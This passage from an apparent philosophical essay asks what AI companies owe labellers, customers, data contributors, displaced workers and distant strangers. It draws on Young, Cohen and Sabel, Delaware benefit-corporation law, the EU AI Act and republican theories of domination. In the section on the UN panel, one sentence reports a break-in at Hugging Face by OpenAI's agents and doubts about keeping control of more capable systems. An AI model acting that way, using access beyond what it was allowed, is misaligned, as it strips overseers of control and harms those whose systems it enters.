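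Himmelreich then considers an argument from national security. Adversaries could use advanced AI for weapons or cyberattacks, and an American lead of a few years would give American companies time to develop AI safely, which might leave the whole world better off. He replies that justice may be a strict requirement rather than one more interest to weigh against security. He also doubts that the restrictions work, because Nvidia designed a chip, the H20, to comply with them, and because they give China a reason to develop its own technology. Finally, governments can abuse the powers they acquire in a crisis.

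Himmelreich's doubts about effectiveness carry more weight than his point about strictness. If a restriction stops someone from using a model to spread a disease, it protects people who have a claim not to be harmed, so there are claims of justice on both sides. He recommends narrower controls, a check on whether they achieve their purpose, and regional cooperation among the countries they exclude.

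### The labeller's wages

Data labellers contribute their judgement, for instance about which images show a tumour or which of two answers is better.

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed how 135 countries govern AI and found that only 39 protect workers. In a foreword, Vilas Dhar, the president of a philanthropic foundation, describes a labeller who is paid by the task while software monitors her and ranks her in a way she cannot see. He offers this as a typical case, not a survey finding. Billy Perrigo's 2023 investigation for *Time* magazine found that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI agreed to pay their employer, the contractor Sama, $12.50 an hour for the work.

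Part of the gap pays for the contractor's managers and offices. The gap can still matter if the labeller is owed fair terms, but if she is owed only duties of humanity, the only question is whether $2 an hour is enough to live on. She can also demand protection from the psychological effects of reading such material, and notice before the work stops. If Anthropic's delay leaves her idle for six weeks, she might reasonably ask for some pay.

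It is much harder to justify giving the labeller a say over whether training begins in January. A caterer who feeds a laboratory's staff for a year also contributes to its research, and nobody thinks the caterer should choose the experiments. The labeller could answer that her work, unlike the caterer's, shapes how the model behaves. That is a good argument for consulting her about the labelling instructions, since she may notice problems that the company's staff miss, but it does not seem to justify giving her a say over the pace of development.

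Defenders of workplace democracy argue instead that people who take orders at work should have a voice in how managers use their authority. German law gives employees half the seats on the largest companies' supervisory boards, which oversee strategy. A labeller whose contractor merely passes on an AI company's instructions could say that she is in much the same position as an employee. But her argument would then rest on the company's authority over her rather than on her contribution.

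### Responsibility along a supply chain

An AI company can respond that the contractor sets the worker's wages. Iris Marion Young developed her "social connection model" of responsibility, set out in a 2006 article, for this sort of case. Her main example was the clothing industry, where a brand in a rich country hires suppliers, who hire subcontractors, who run the sweatshops.

Young contrasted her model with a liability model, in which holding whoever wrongfully caused a harm responsible usually clears everyone else. The liability model is right for a theft but works less well for low wages that result from thousands of people acting within the law. Young thought that everyone whose actions contribute to such an outcome shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility is mainly forward-looking, and people can meet it only by acting together. How much each person should do depends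 on their power to change the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and whether they can act through an existing group.

Under Young's model, an AI company cannot excuse itself by pointing to the contractor, because it has a lot of power and benefits a lot. The model also gives some responsibility to people who might prefer to see themselves only as claimants. The owner in Lyon buys a product made partly with low-paid labelling, so she should press the company on wages as well as on its treatment of customers. The labeller also has some responsibility, because she has the strongest interest in change and can perhaps join a union.

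Kenya's government also has power over the labeller's conditions, but maybe not much. Dhar argues that many countries in the Global South adopt non-binding rules because they lack bargaining power over companies whose technology they depend on. Adams and colleagues found that where a country had an active framework for an area of AI policy, binding instruments covered that area in 22% of cases in the Global South and 58% in the North. The statist's advice to take her complaint to her own state may therefore not help the labeller much.

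On Young's account, however, a company shares its responsibility with thousands of others and can meet it in many ways, so it does not obviously owe that responsibility to one labeller. The labeller can criticise Anthropic for doing nothing about wages in its supply chain, but to show that the company wrongs her, she needs something more definite, such as an agreed minimum wage that the company lets its contractors ignore.

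### Customers and free users

Paying customers gain a further claim when they come to depend on the product. Their payments alone don't give them one, because a fairly priced product already repays them. The owner in Lyon has trained staff, written software and signed contracts with her own clients on the assumption that the model will remain available. If the company encouraged her to do so, it should not withdraw the model overnight without a serious reason. She can ask for notice, a transition period and probably a refund.

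A customer's claim covers decisions to withdraw, restrict or reprice a system she already uses, but not a decision to delay the next one, unless she bought access in advance relying on a promised release date.

Free users are much more numerous. Adams and colleagues report that 53% of the world's population has used generative AI tools, though any one company's users are only some of these people. Although free users pay nothing, Himmelreich points out that each additional user can supply data that helps a company improve its models, and better models attract more users. A student who corrects a chatbot's mistake, for example, may be labelling data for the company without pay.

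A customer can demand to know what the company does with her conversations, and can demand the right to refuse those uses. Her claim to continued service is weaker, unless the company led her to rely on it for something important. A person who tried a chatbot once in 2024 has hardly any tie to the company. If that were enough for a vote on training schedules, a huge number of people would have one, for a reason that has little to do with economic cooperation.

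### People whose writing trained the models

Many more people have contributed to AI without using it. Companies train models on vast amounts of text and images, most of it made by people who intended it for other audiences and never heard from the company. A US citizen who avoids AI products may still have contributed through a blog or restaurant reviews.

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a "Right to AI" partly on this basis. They note that people create data in many social settings, while a few organisations collect it and decide how to use it. When companies sell public knowledge without returning benefits to the communities that produced it, they call this "data enclosure". They think communities should own and manage data collectively, for instance through local data trusts, because it is a social product. They also want people to have a "power right" to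 help set AI's objectives and acceptable risks, which goes well beyond a right to an explanation or correction.

The part of this argument about contribution is strong. Frontier language models would not exist without text that people wrote, so the company cannot claim to have made its model alone. Himmelreich's comparison with natural resources lacked this point about contribution.

"Enclosure" doesn't quite fit, because villagers lost their grazing when landowners enclosed common fields, whereas a blog stays where it was when a company copies it. The writer loses something only if the model later competes with her, as it may if people ask it questions that they used to ask her. Each contribution is also tiny. The model would be the same without one person's restaurant reviews, so any claim of this kind probably belongs to a large group, and an unorganised group is hard to pay or consult.

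Novelists and other professional authors can show a more definite contribution. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the authors received money because of how the company obtained its copies. The argument from data production implies that the company would owe them something even if it had bought every book.

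A writer whose work was used to train a model could plausibly ask for payment, for credit, or for her work to be left out of the next training run. A community might ask for cheap access to a model that learned from its language. How to share such benefits, and with whom, is a separate problem. These demands concern the use of the data and the gains from it. Mushkani and colleagues also want contributors to help decide which risks are acceptable, but having written a restaurant review doesn't seem to entitle someone to do that. They have other arguments for the right, including one from democratic legitimacy that relies on a version of the all-affected principle. That argument would support a say over risk, but it would apply equally to people who contributed no data.

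### Suppliers

The size of a contribution to AI development seems a poor measure of how much say the contributor should have, because by that measure chipmakers would have the most. Himmelreich put Nvidia's share of the market for training chips at about 80% in 2025, and three American companies controlled roughly 65% of the cloud services that host AI. AI companies could not train models without suppliers like these, but it would be odd to conclude that justice entitles Nvidia to decide how fast AI develops. Nvidia has a contract and can protect its own interests in negotiations.

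This suggests that contribution matters most when contributors had little power to negotiate the terms. A small firm that has built a factory to serve one AI company may need notice before the company cancels an order, because it cannot easily find another buyer. If Anthropic's delay postpones a delivery, the supplier may have a claim to compensation, but it has no claim that training must go ahead so that it can keep selling parts.

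### People who lose their work

A translator in Dakar loses most of her clients because they now use an AI model. She has never worked for the company that built it or done business with it. A factory worker in a country that exports clothes loses her job because a foreign rival uses AI to automate production. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, expect such effects to be worst in countries with long-standing vulnerabilities, such as dependence on labour-intensive, export-led industry.

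Neither woman cooperates with the AI company. The translator competes with it, and the factory worker may never have heard of it. If duties of fairness hold only among people who produce something together, the company owes the two women nothing beyond what it owes everyone, although they may lose far more than a labeller who is paid a dollar too little. The view also has the awkward implication that the company owes fair terms to fewer people each time it replaces labellers with software.

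One answer is that these losses are sad but wrong nobody. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that someone who succeeds in a crowded profession benefits from other people's disappointment, and that the losers have no right to be spared it unless he used fraud, treachery or force. Opening a cheaper bakery does not wrong the baker across the street. This argument is persuasive for bakeries, but less so if one technology reduces the value of many kinds of work at once. The baker can usually find another trade, while a translator who retrains as a copywriter may meet the same competitor there. Her published translations could also be in the training data, and so may have helped to create that competitor. That would give her a tie to the company, but only as a writer owed a share, and a few cents for her translations would not replace her income.

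James's account does more for the factory worker. She and the foreign company both take part in the practice of trade, even though they never deal with each other, and his first principle requires trading countries to protect people whom trade harms. If foreign competition leaves her with worse prospects than she would have had in a country that did not trade, she can demand wage insurance, retraining or a temporary barrier to imports. Her claim is against the governments that maintain the practice, including foreign ones, so it would not limit what the AI company could release. The principle also covers only the harms of trade, so it would not help an American translator who lost her work to an American model.

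Young's model is broader, because it covers people who contribute to the same social process, whether or not they cooperate. An AI company contributes to the translator's loss, and so do the clients who switch to its model and the governments that write the market's rules. They would all share responsibility for seeing that she can make a living. But here too, she cannot easily turn a shared responsibility into a demand that one company slow down.

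Other people lose because the new economy excludes them. ORF Middle East reports that corporate investment in AI reached $581.7 billion in 2025, more than twice the total for the year before, and that most of it went to economies that already dominate research and hardware. Countries without much digital infrastructure risk being left out. A person in such a country may never label data or pay for a model, and on an account that bases claims on cooperation, her exclusion gives her weaker grounds for complaint. *Cosmopolitanism and Social Equality* (Cossette-Lefebvre, 2022) rejects the assumption behind this result, that people owe one another equality only within existing relations.

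A defender of the cooperative view could say that he never meant it to cover every claim. The view explains why the labeller can ask for a better wage but the traveller at the well cannot ask for half the water. But a view limited in this way hardly applies to the dangers Amodei lists. If an engineered disease reached the farmer in Chad, for example, his complaint would not be about his share of the gains.

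## Institutional ties: company law, company promises and international bodies

The farmer in Chad trades with no AI company, but he lives under institutions that reach further than trade. Chad belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the United Nations. The American companies that build frontier AI exist legally because of company law, and several of them have made public promises about how they will behave. Even without a world state, any of these might tie a company to people outside it, so that it owes the farmer more than the duties of humanity.

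### Rules without a state

Nagel holds, in short, that there is no justice outside the state. Cohen and Sabel (2006) pose this thesis as a question in their Latin title, *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, and distinguish two positions. Strong statism holds that people who share no state owe one another only humanitarian help. Weak statism holds only that equality depends on a shared state, so people who share no state may still owe one another more than humanitarian help, though less than equality. Cohen and Sabel argue against strong statism, and their argument can succeed even if weak statism is true.

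The WTO is one of Cohen and Sabel's main examples. Its members cannot pick which of its rules to follow, and a country that leaves risks losing access to foreign markets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Cohen and Sabel's conclusion that such a body has a "direct rule-making relationship" with ordinary people in its member countries. A body that makes rules with serious consequences for people who cannot realistically avoid them owes those people what Cohen and Sabel call inclusion. It must take their interests into account and be able to give them reasons for its rules, but it does not have to give them equal shares.

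Suppose the WTO adopted a patent rule that made a useful medicine more expensive in Chad, though nobody died or went hungry. It seems plausible that Chadians could ask whether anyone had considered them and why the rule was worth the higher price. A strong statist has to say that they have no complaint of justice, which seems less plausible. One can reject strong statism without becoming a cosmopolitan. *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* (Lowry 2008), for example, endorses Nagel's political approach but rejects his strong statism.

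Cohen and Sabel argue that everyone knows a poor country has no real option of staying out of the WTO. They therefore call it "almost facetious" to reply that Chadians should complain to their own government because it chose to join. Their answer works for the WTO, but it makes the argument depend on how hard it is to leave, which varies a lot between international bodies.

AI companies also make rules about which countries may use a model, what customers may do with it and which requests it should refuse. The software owner in Lyon has a better case than a student for hearing the company's reasons and being able to object before it changes the terms, because she would need months to rebuild her product, while the student can switch chatbots in a minute. This argument fits the choice Anthropic faces in January much less well, because starting to train a model may change the lives of people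 outside the company but does not set a rule they must follow.

### When there is no institution yet

Cohen and Sabel begin from bodies that already exist, while Ronzoni (2009), in *The Global Order as a Potential Case of Background Injustice*, asks when people are required to set one up. She uses Rawls's idea of background justice. For example, a hundred fair sales of farmland may leave one family owning a whole valley, after which nobody can bargain with the family on fair terms. Since each sale was fair, the buyers and sellers could not have prevented this by dealing honestly. An institution, such as an inheritance tax, is needed to keep the conditions for later bargains fair.

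Ronzoni argues that the same problem can arise between countries and companies. If they interact under unjustifiable background conditions, such as a severe imbalance of bargaining power, justice may require an institution to regulate them. She discusses tax competition, escalating tariffs and company relocations. A company that can build its next data centre in any of ten countries can make their governments compete to offer it better terms.

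On this view, the lack of a world authority may itself be the injustice, so Ronzoni doesn't need to prove that a global basic structure already exists. In a separate essay, Ronzoni finds no conclusive case that such a structure exists.

Competition between AI companies seems like a relation that could give outsiders a claim over a company's development decisions. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that each company can slow its own work but none can slow the others, so all of them move faster than any of them thinks wise. An institution that bound every company could solve this.

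But the argument does not yet cover the farmer. Ronzoni's examples involve parties who deal with one another, and the farmer is not bargaining with anyone in the AI race. The companies might want a common limit on their speed for their own sake, much as rival shops might all prefer to close on Sundays. That would give them a reason to agree on a limit, but it would not show that they owed him one. That conclusion requires a further premise that the conditions of the race must be justifiable to people who bear its risks without taking part.

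### Delaware's public benefit corporations

Company law is a much more definite institution, and one part of it explicitly mentions people outside the company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a for-profit company can register as a public benefit corporation by naming one or more public benefits in its certificate of incorporation. Section 365(a) requires Anthropic's directors to balance the interests of the stockholders, the named benefits and "the best interests of those materially affected by the corporation's conduct".

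The statute does not limit "those materially affected" to customers or Americans. The farmer would presumably qualify if a disease designed with a company's model reached his village. By itself, section 365(a) looks a little like the all-affected principle, though it offers people consideration rather than influence.

Section 365(b) makes clear that the public benefit rules give people outside the company no claim. Under those rules, a director does not have "any duty to any person" merely because the company's conduct affects that person's interests or because that person has an interest in the named benefit.

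Because of the words "by virtue of", the provision cancels only duties that would otherwise arise from the public benefit rules. Negligence and contract law still apply. Someone whom the company carelessly injures can sue it as she could any other company.

Section 367 limits who can sue over the balancing itself. Plaintiffs must own "at least 2% of the corporation's outstanding shares" or, if the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and shares worth $2 million. For a private company worth $1 trillion, 2% is $20 billion. Listing the company would lower the threshold to $2 million, which is still far beyond the means of the labeller in Nairobi. In any case, anyone who buys enough shares to sue is no longer an outsider, because they own part of the company.

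Even a shareholder with standing would probably lose. A director satisfies her duties if she is well informed, has no personal stake in the decision, and avoids a choice that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Anthropic's board could very likely meet that test in January whether it chose to train or to wait. The board must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well the company has served the people it affects, but it has to publish the report only if the company's certificate or bylaws require it.

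The statute mainly protects directors who want to spend money on something other than profit. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the directors of the classified-advertising site craigslist, who had tried to defend its community-service culture against eBay, a minority shareholder. The court held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company could not put such a mission ahead of stockholder value. A public benefit corporation's board that delays a profitable model has much less to fear from such a suit. Outsiders may benefit a lot from this freedom, but they cannot require the board to use it.

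Among the leading developers, the Delaware statute covers Anthropic and, since October 2025, OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. Unusually, under terms negotiated with Delaware's attorney general, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. That puts outsiders' interests first, but outsiders must rely on the attorney general to enforce the terms. Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta are ordinary corporations. Elon Musk's xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024. Developers such as Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China come under other countries' company law.

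### Promises to humanity

OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". In its 2018 charter, the company said its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity. Anthropic says its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

The term "fiduciary duty" implies that someone holds a claim. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance has such a duty to the child, who can sue him for a definite sum if he spends the money on himself. Humanity is owed no definite sum, and its members would give OpenAI conflicting instructions. It seems better to read these missions as aims, since a charity can aim to end hunger without owing any particular hungry person a meal.

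A more specific promise can create a claim. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains promises by the assurance they give. Suppose a man tells his neighbour he will drive her to hospital on Tuesday. He knows she wants to be sure of the lift and speaks to assure her of it, and she cancels her taxi. On Scanlon's account, he must now drive her unless she releases him or something important prevents him. If he had only mentioned to people in a bus queue that he usually drives past the hospital on Tuesdays, he would owe them nothing, even if one of them later relied on his remark.

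Other philosophers think a promise binds because it gives the listener authority over the decision, whether or not she relies on the promise. On this view too, a particular person must be able to accept the promise and to waive it.

In 1999 the English Court of Appeal held a health authority to a promise of this kind. The authority had told Pamela Coughlan and a few other severely disabled patients that Mardon House would be their home for as long as they chose to live there, and later decided to close it. The court ruled as it did partly because the promise was made to only a few people and so resembled a contract. The ruling concerns public bodies, but the same consideration seems relevant to companies. A statement looks more like an announcement of policy the more people it addresses and the less it offers each of them.

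### The pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and the new version of the policy no longer requires a pause when competitors are close behind.

People had relied on the pledge to very different degrees. Because of it, a researcher may have turned down a better-paid job elsewhere, and a hospital may have signed a long contract with Anthropic even though a rival was cheaper. Both can say the company invited them to count on the pledge and that they gave something up as a result. The US citizen who uses no AI products may have read about it in a newspaper and worried a little less, but she did nothing differently, and the farmer in Chad never heard of it.

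Anthropic can reply that the policy included a procedure for revising it with the board's approval. A careful reader could therefore expect the company to follow the pledge until it openly changed it, but not to keep it for ever. This reply is reasonable, but a pledge to stop is valuable mainly when stopping would hurt the company, which is also when the company will most want to revise it. If Anthropic won people's trust by presenting the pledge as a constraint on itself, it cannot later treat the pledge as only a plan.

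The pledge therefore probably gave those who relied on it a claim to notice and an explanation, and perhaps gave the hospital a claim to leave its contract without a penalty. It is much less plausible that it gave everyone on Earth a claim that Anthropic stop training. If Anthropic had made the promise to each of eight billion people individually, any one of them could have kept the old policy in force by refusing to release the company from it. Nobody who read the pledge in 2023 could have thought it gave them that power.

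A company can bind itself more firmly by giving an outsider the power to stop its decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three stages: a laboratory first publishes who can stop its decisions, then signs a contract that lets an outsider stop them, and finally comes under a law that makes the arrangement permanent. At most laboratories today, they write, an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". In September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed their companies to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, but these promises have not given outsiders the power to stop decisions. An evaluation firm that hired staff for the work would have a serious complaint if a company then shut it out, but the farmer's position would not change.

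### The European Commission

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a public body powers over AI developers that do not depend on a company's promises. The duties that the EU's AI Act places on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer, test a model itself and require the developer to reduce serious risks. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, have the model withdrawn, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

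These powers mostly concern models that a company puts on the European market. The Act largely does not regulate research and testing before release. The Commission therefore could not simply forbid Anthropic to begin training in January, but it could later keep the finished model out of Europe. A company that expects this may train more carefully.

The owner in Lyon gets more from the Act than most people. Because she builds a product on someone else's model, the developer has to supply her with technical information about it, and she can complain to the Commission if the developer breaks the rules. The Act does not entitle her to continued access, so it would not have helped her when Fable 5 disappeared in June.

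Her neighbour, who builds nothing, has a weaker claim. He can complain to a national authority, but only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and he cannot make it open a case. If he is an EU citizen, he can vote for the European Parliament, which passed the Act together with the member governments. He has no say over any particular model, but he has a small share in making the rules and a regulator that can act for him.

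The farmer in Chad may also benefit, since a company that makes a model safer for Europe will probably sell the same model elsewhere. But he had no part in writing the rules, and if the EU weakened them, he could not vote against the people responsible.

### The UN panel and the Geneva Dialogue

The UN has included far more people but given them far less power. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution that set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the panel to analyse existing research and issue one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year.

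The panel's 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, serve in a personal capacity. They published a preliminary report in July 2026 and a brief on 21 September about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel concluded that stopping this incident offered no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

The panel gives residents of member states information that does not come from the companies. A Chadian journalist, for example, can use it to ask her government about its plans. The panel's task does not include inspecting laboratories, and it cannot order a company or a government to act.

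The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states and describes the meeting as the first universal forum on AI governance with a General Assembly mandate. Every government had an equal seat. Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions in the months before, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The farmer could in principle have sent one, but nobody would have been obliged to answer him.

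His government can hold a seat without speaking for him, and the submissions give some evidence of this. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and regulate AI. Most other groups put safety first, though the people who send submissions to the UN are not a representative sample. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries that includes Chad, did not mention human rights, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay all invoked human rights law. EJIL: Talk! found that the statements had the most in common on access to AI technology and contained very little about a forum that could keep AI development from threatening peace or security.

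The UN's other efforts have similar limits. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, the General Assembly's president, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible" when asked how the Global South could get more than "a performative seat at the table". The same week, the UN launched an AI for Good Global Commission whose members include executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft but nobody from civil society.

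Cohen and Sabel argue that a body owes people inclusion because it makes rules that matter to them, but this argument fits these institutions awkwardly. The Dialogue is open to almost everyone, but it makes no rules, and its next meeting is not until May 2027. The Commission makes rules that matter but answers mainly to Europeans.

### Whether an institution creates the claim

A rule that everyone must drive on the right gives people a claim that other drivers do so, which nobody had before the rule. A law against murder recognises a claim people already had, because murder wronged its victims before there were laws against it. The law adds police and courts to protect that claim.

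Some of the claims described above come from a law or a promise. The owner in Lyon can demand technical information under the AI Act, and the hospital could demand notice because Anthropic had made a pledge. Without the Act and the pledge, no company would have owed them the information or the notice.

Banai and Ronzoni (2011), in *Global Social Justice*, defend a method that gives institutions a larger role by treating existing practices as "constitutive of principles of justice". On this view, what people owe one another depends partly on what they already do together. This explains why members of a trading system and members of a family owe one another different things. The method is less able to explain what is owed to people who bear the effects of a practice without taking part in it.

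If institutions created every claim, a company could avoid claims by avoiding institutions. It could give up its benefit status, as xAI did, withdraw its pledges, or never make any. Governments would have a similar incentive not to build international bodies. Nagel himself observed that rich countries want more global governance without the obligations that might come with it.

Avoiding an institution is often innocent. If a man never offers his neighbour a lift, he owes her none and she has no complaint. But it would be strange if a company could escape a complaint by avoiding an institution while it kept doing what people complain about. Ronzoni's view rules this out where the parties already deal with one another on unfair terms, because those dealings can themselves require an institution. Cohen and Sabel's view protects less against it, because a company that makes no rules for outsiders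 may still endanger them.

If Anthropic stopped selling its models in Europe to escape the Commission's oversight, the owner in Lyon would lose both the model and her right to technical information about it. She would have little reason to object to losing that right once she no longer had the model. But someone in another country could still use the model to design a disease that reached Lyon. If people there had a claim to protection from it while Anthropic did business in France, it is hard to see how the company could cancel that claim by ending its business there.

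## Unchecked power: claims of people who depend on a company they cannot hold to account

The owner of the software firm in Lyon has a contract with her AI supplier and some rights under the EU's AI Act, but neither would let her stop the supplier from withdrawing the model her product runs on. Suppose that the supplier treats her well and has no plans to withdraw anything. On most of the views so far she then has nothing to complain about, because nobody has coerced her, underpaid her or broken a promise to her. Republicans think she may have a complaint already. (The name comes from the Roman republic and has nothing to do with the American party.)

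### Freedom and permission

A Roman slave with an indulgent master could spend his days much as he liked, but he was still a slave. Philip Pettit (2026) gives a modern example in *Domination and Subordination*. An employer has the power to fire a worker for speaking out about the government, but at election time he lets her say what she wants. Nobody interferes with her, but she can speak only because her employer allows it. For Pettit, who helped revive the republican idea of freedom, that makes her unfree.

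In Pettit's terms, one agent interferes in another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (such as by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates someone in a choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, even if it never does.

Nearly everyone has some power of this sort over somebody, so Pettit reserves the serious complaint for power over basic liberties. These are the choices people need to flourish in their own society, such as speaking, moving house, making contracts and obtaining material resources. The list changes with technology. He thinks people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. The protection need not be complete, and the law need not provide all of it, since a rich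 man may leave his neighbours alone because he would hate to be ostracised.

Frank Lovett, who has often written with Pettit, gave a more detailed account in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010). He holds that a person is dominated to the extent that she depends on a social relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over her. Each of his three conditions is a matter of degree. The first is dependence, which Lovett measures by how much she would lose by leaving. A lodger who can rent a similar room next door tomorrow hardly depends on her landlord. The second is an imbalance of power, which exists if the landlord can do much more to her than she can do to him. The third is arbitrariness, which means that no effective rules or procedures, known to everyone concerned, constrain the landlord from outside. If a court would stop him from evicting her without cause, he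 has less arbitrary power over her, however much he owns.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Programmers use Cursor to write software with AI models from several companies. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not supply future ones, including Astra. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It named the developers who used its models in Cursor as the people most affected.

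Cursor itself depended little on OpenAI. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said he had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but he put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5%, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. A developer who wanted to keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor could connect her own OpenAI account or go through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Those routes would free her from the dispute between the two companies, but she would still depend on OpenAI.

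The imbalance of power between OpenAI and Cursor is less clear than the notice suggests. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* noted that Cursor could only move the end date earlier. But Cursor's new owner could afford $60 billion for it and builds its own AI models, and Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less". An individual developer had no such power, and neither company would have noticed if she had cancelled her subscription in protest.

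Arbitrariness is the hardest of the three to judge. OpenAI could cancel the contract only within a limited period after a change of ownership, and it gave the longest notice the contract provided. It also had evidence for its worry. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk took over, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. However, OpenAI decided for itself whether this was a good enough reason, and it had another possible motive. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that OpenAI sells a competing tool, Codex, which stood to gain. The developers were not parties to the contract and had probably never seen it, so it did little to constrain OpenAI on their behalf.

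On Lovett's conditions, OpenAI hardly dominated Cursor. It had moderate dominating power over developers who had built their work around its models, and very little over those who could happily switch to another company's. It is doubtful that Pettit would count this as a serious wrong, since choosing a favourite model from a menu is not a basic liberty, though earning a living probably depends on some basic liberties.

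OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of cutting it off in November, as it had planned. On 2 December it agreed to keep supplying the tool, by then called Grok Build, in return for stronger protections over how SpaceX used its models. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes Astra. Someone who objects only to actual interference will say that the developers suffered little more than worry. A republican will reply that they kept their access because two companies reached a deal, and that they had no more control over that access in December than in August.

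### The firm in Lyon

The Lyon firm is more like one of those developers than like Cursor, but it depends on its supplier more than most of them do, because its owner would need months to rebuild her product. Suppose the product runs on GPT-5 mini. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that OpenAI gave six months' notice of the model's shutdown, as it usually does for generally available models. The replacement OpenAI recommends costs four times as much for input text and two and a half times as much for output text, though a cheaper model may be good enough.

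Six months' notice makes OpenAI's power over her less arbitrary than it would be if the company withdrew models without notice. How much less depends on where the rule comes from. A court can hold OpenAI to the notice period if it is in her contract, but if it is only company policy, OpenAI can shorten it, much as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause training. A law that fixed the period would satisfy Lovett, even if she had no part in making it. Pettit would probably also want her to be able to contest how the company applied it.

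Competition protects her too. If several companies sell models that suit her equally well and she can switch easily, none of them has much power over her. She may still need one of them, just as a worker who can leave any employer may still need a job. This is a problem for republicans, because domination requires somebody who dominates. *Cities, Structural Power, and the All-Affected Principle* (Hayward, 2024) describes a much graver case of the same kind. A parent in Detroit in the 1970s could not have named one person who put her child in a segregated school, because the segregation came largely from choices that nobody coordinated. White families, for example, moved to suburbs where federal mortgage rules rewarded them for buying.

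Pettit answers that a person can have a complaint even if nobody has wronged her. He thinks that when a new technology makes people's skills worthless, the state owes them the means to live, partly so that nobody can exploit their need. This would help the translator in Dakar who loses her clients to an AI model, but her complaint would be against Senegal, not the company.

### The farmer, who has nothing to exit from

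Lovett's first condition is hard to apply to the farmer in Chad, who has no dealings with an AI company and so has no relationship to leave. One could conclude that he does not depend on the company at all, which fits Lovett's definition better because it mentions a social relationship. One could also conclude that he depends on it completely, because he cannot move anywhere its mistakes would not reach him. This reading fits the reason for the condition, which is that people who cannot get away have to put up with whatever the other party does.

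Pettit's definition of domination doesn't require a relationship. He holds that a mugger who corners a stranger dominates him for as long as the opportunity lasts. The victim doesn't have to know about the domination either. If someone learns years later that another person could have interfered with her at will, she learns that she was less free than she thought. So the farmer's claim doesn't depend on his having heard of Anthropic.

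A better reason for doubt is that interference, for Pettit, is something an agent does knowingly. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, illustrates this with a passenger who takes a woman's favourite seat on the Metro several stops before she boards. The passenger has upset her plans but has not made her less free in the republican sense. A company whose model helps a stranger make a disease has likewise not decided to take anything away from the farmer. The stranger would interfere with the farmer gravely, but does not dominate him until such a person exists and has the means.

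Pettit does list the power to act with "negligent indifference" to other people's interests among the powers that the law should restrain, and that is closer to the farmer's situation. If a company's directors know that a release is dangerous and can decide, without answering to anyone, how much danger strangers will bear, it is natural to call their power unchecked, but this extends the idea of domination a long way. The employer in Pettit's example can make a particular worker do what he wants by threatening her job. An AI company has no such hold over the farmer, who will plant the same crops whatever it decides.

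### Users, voters and weak governments

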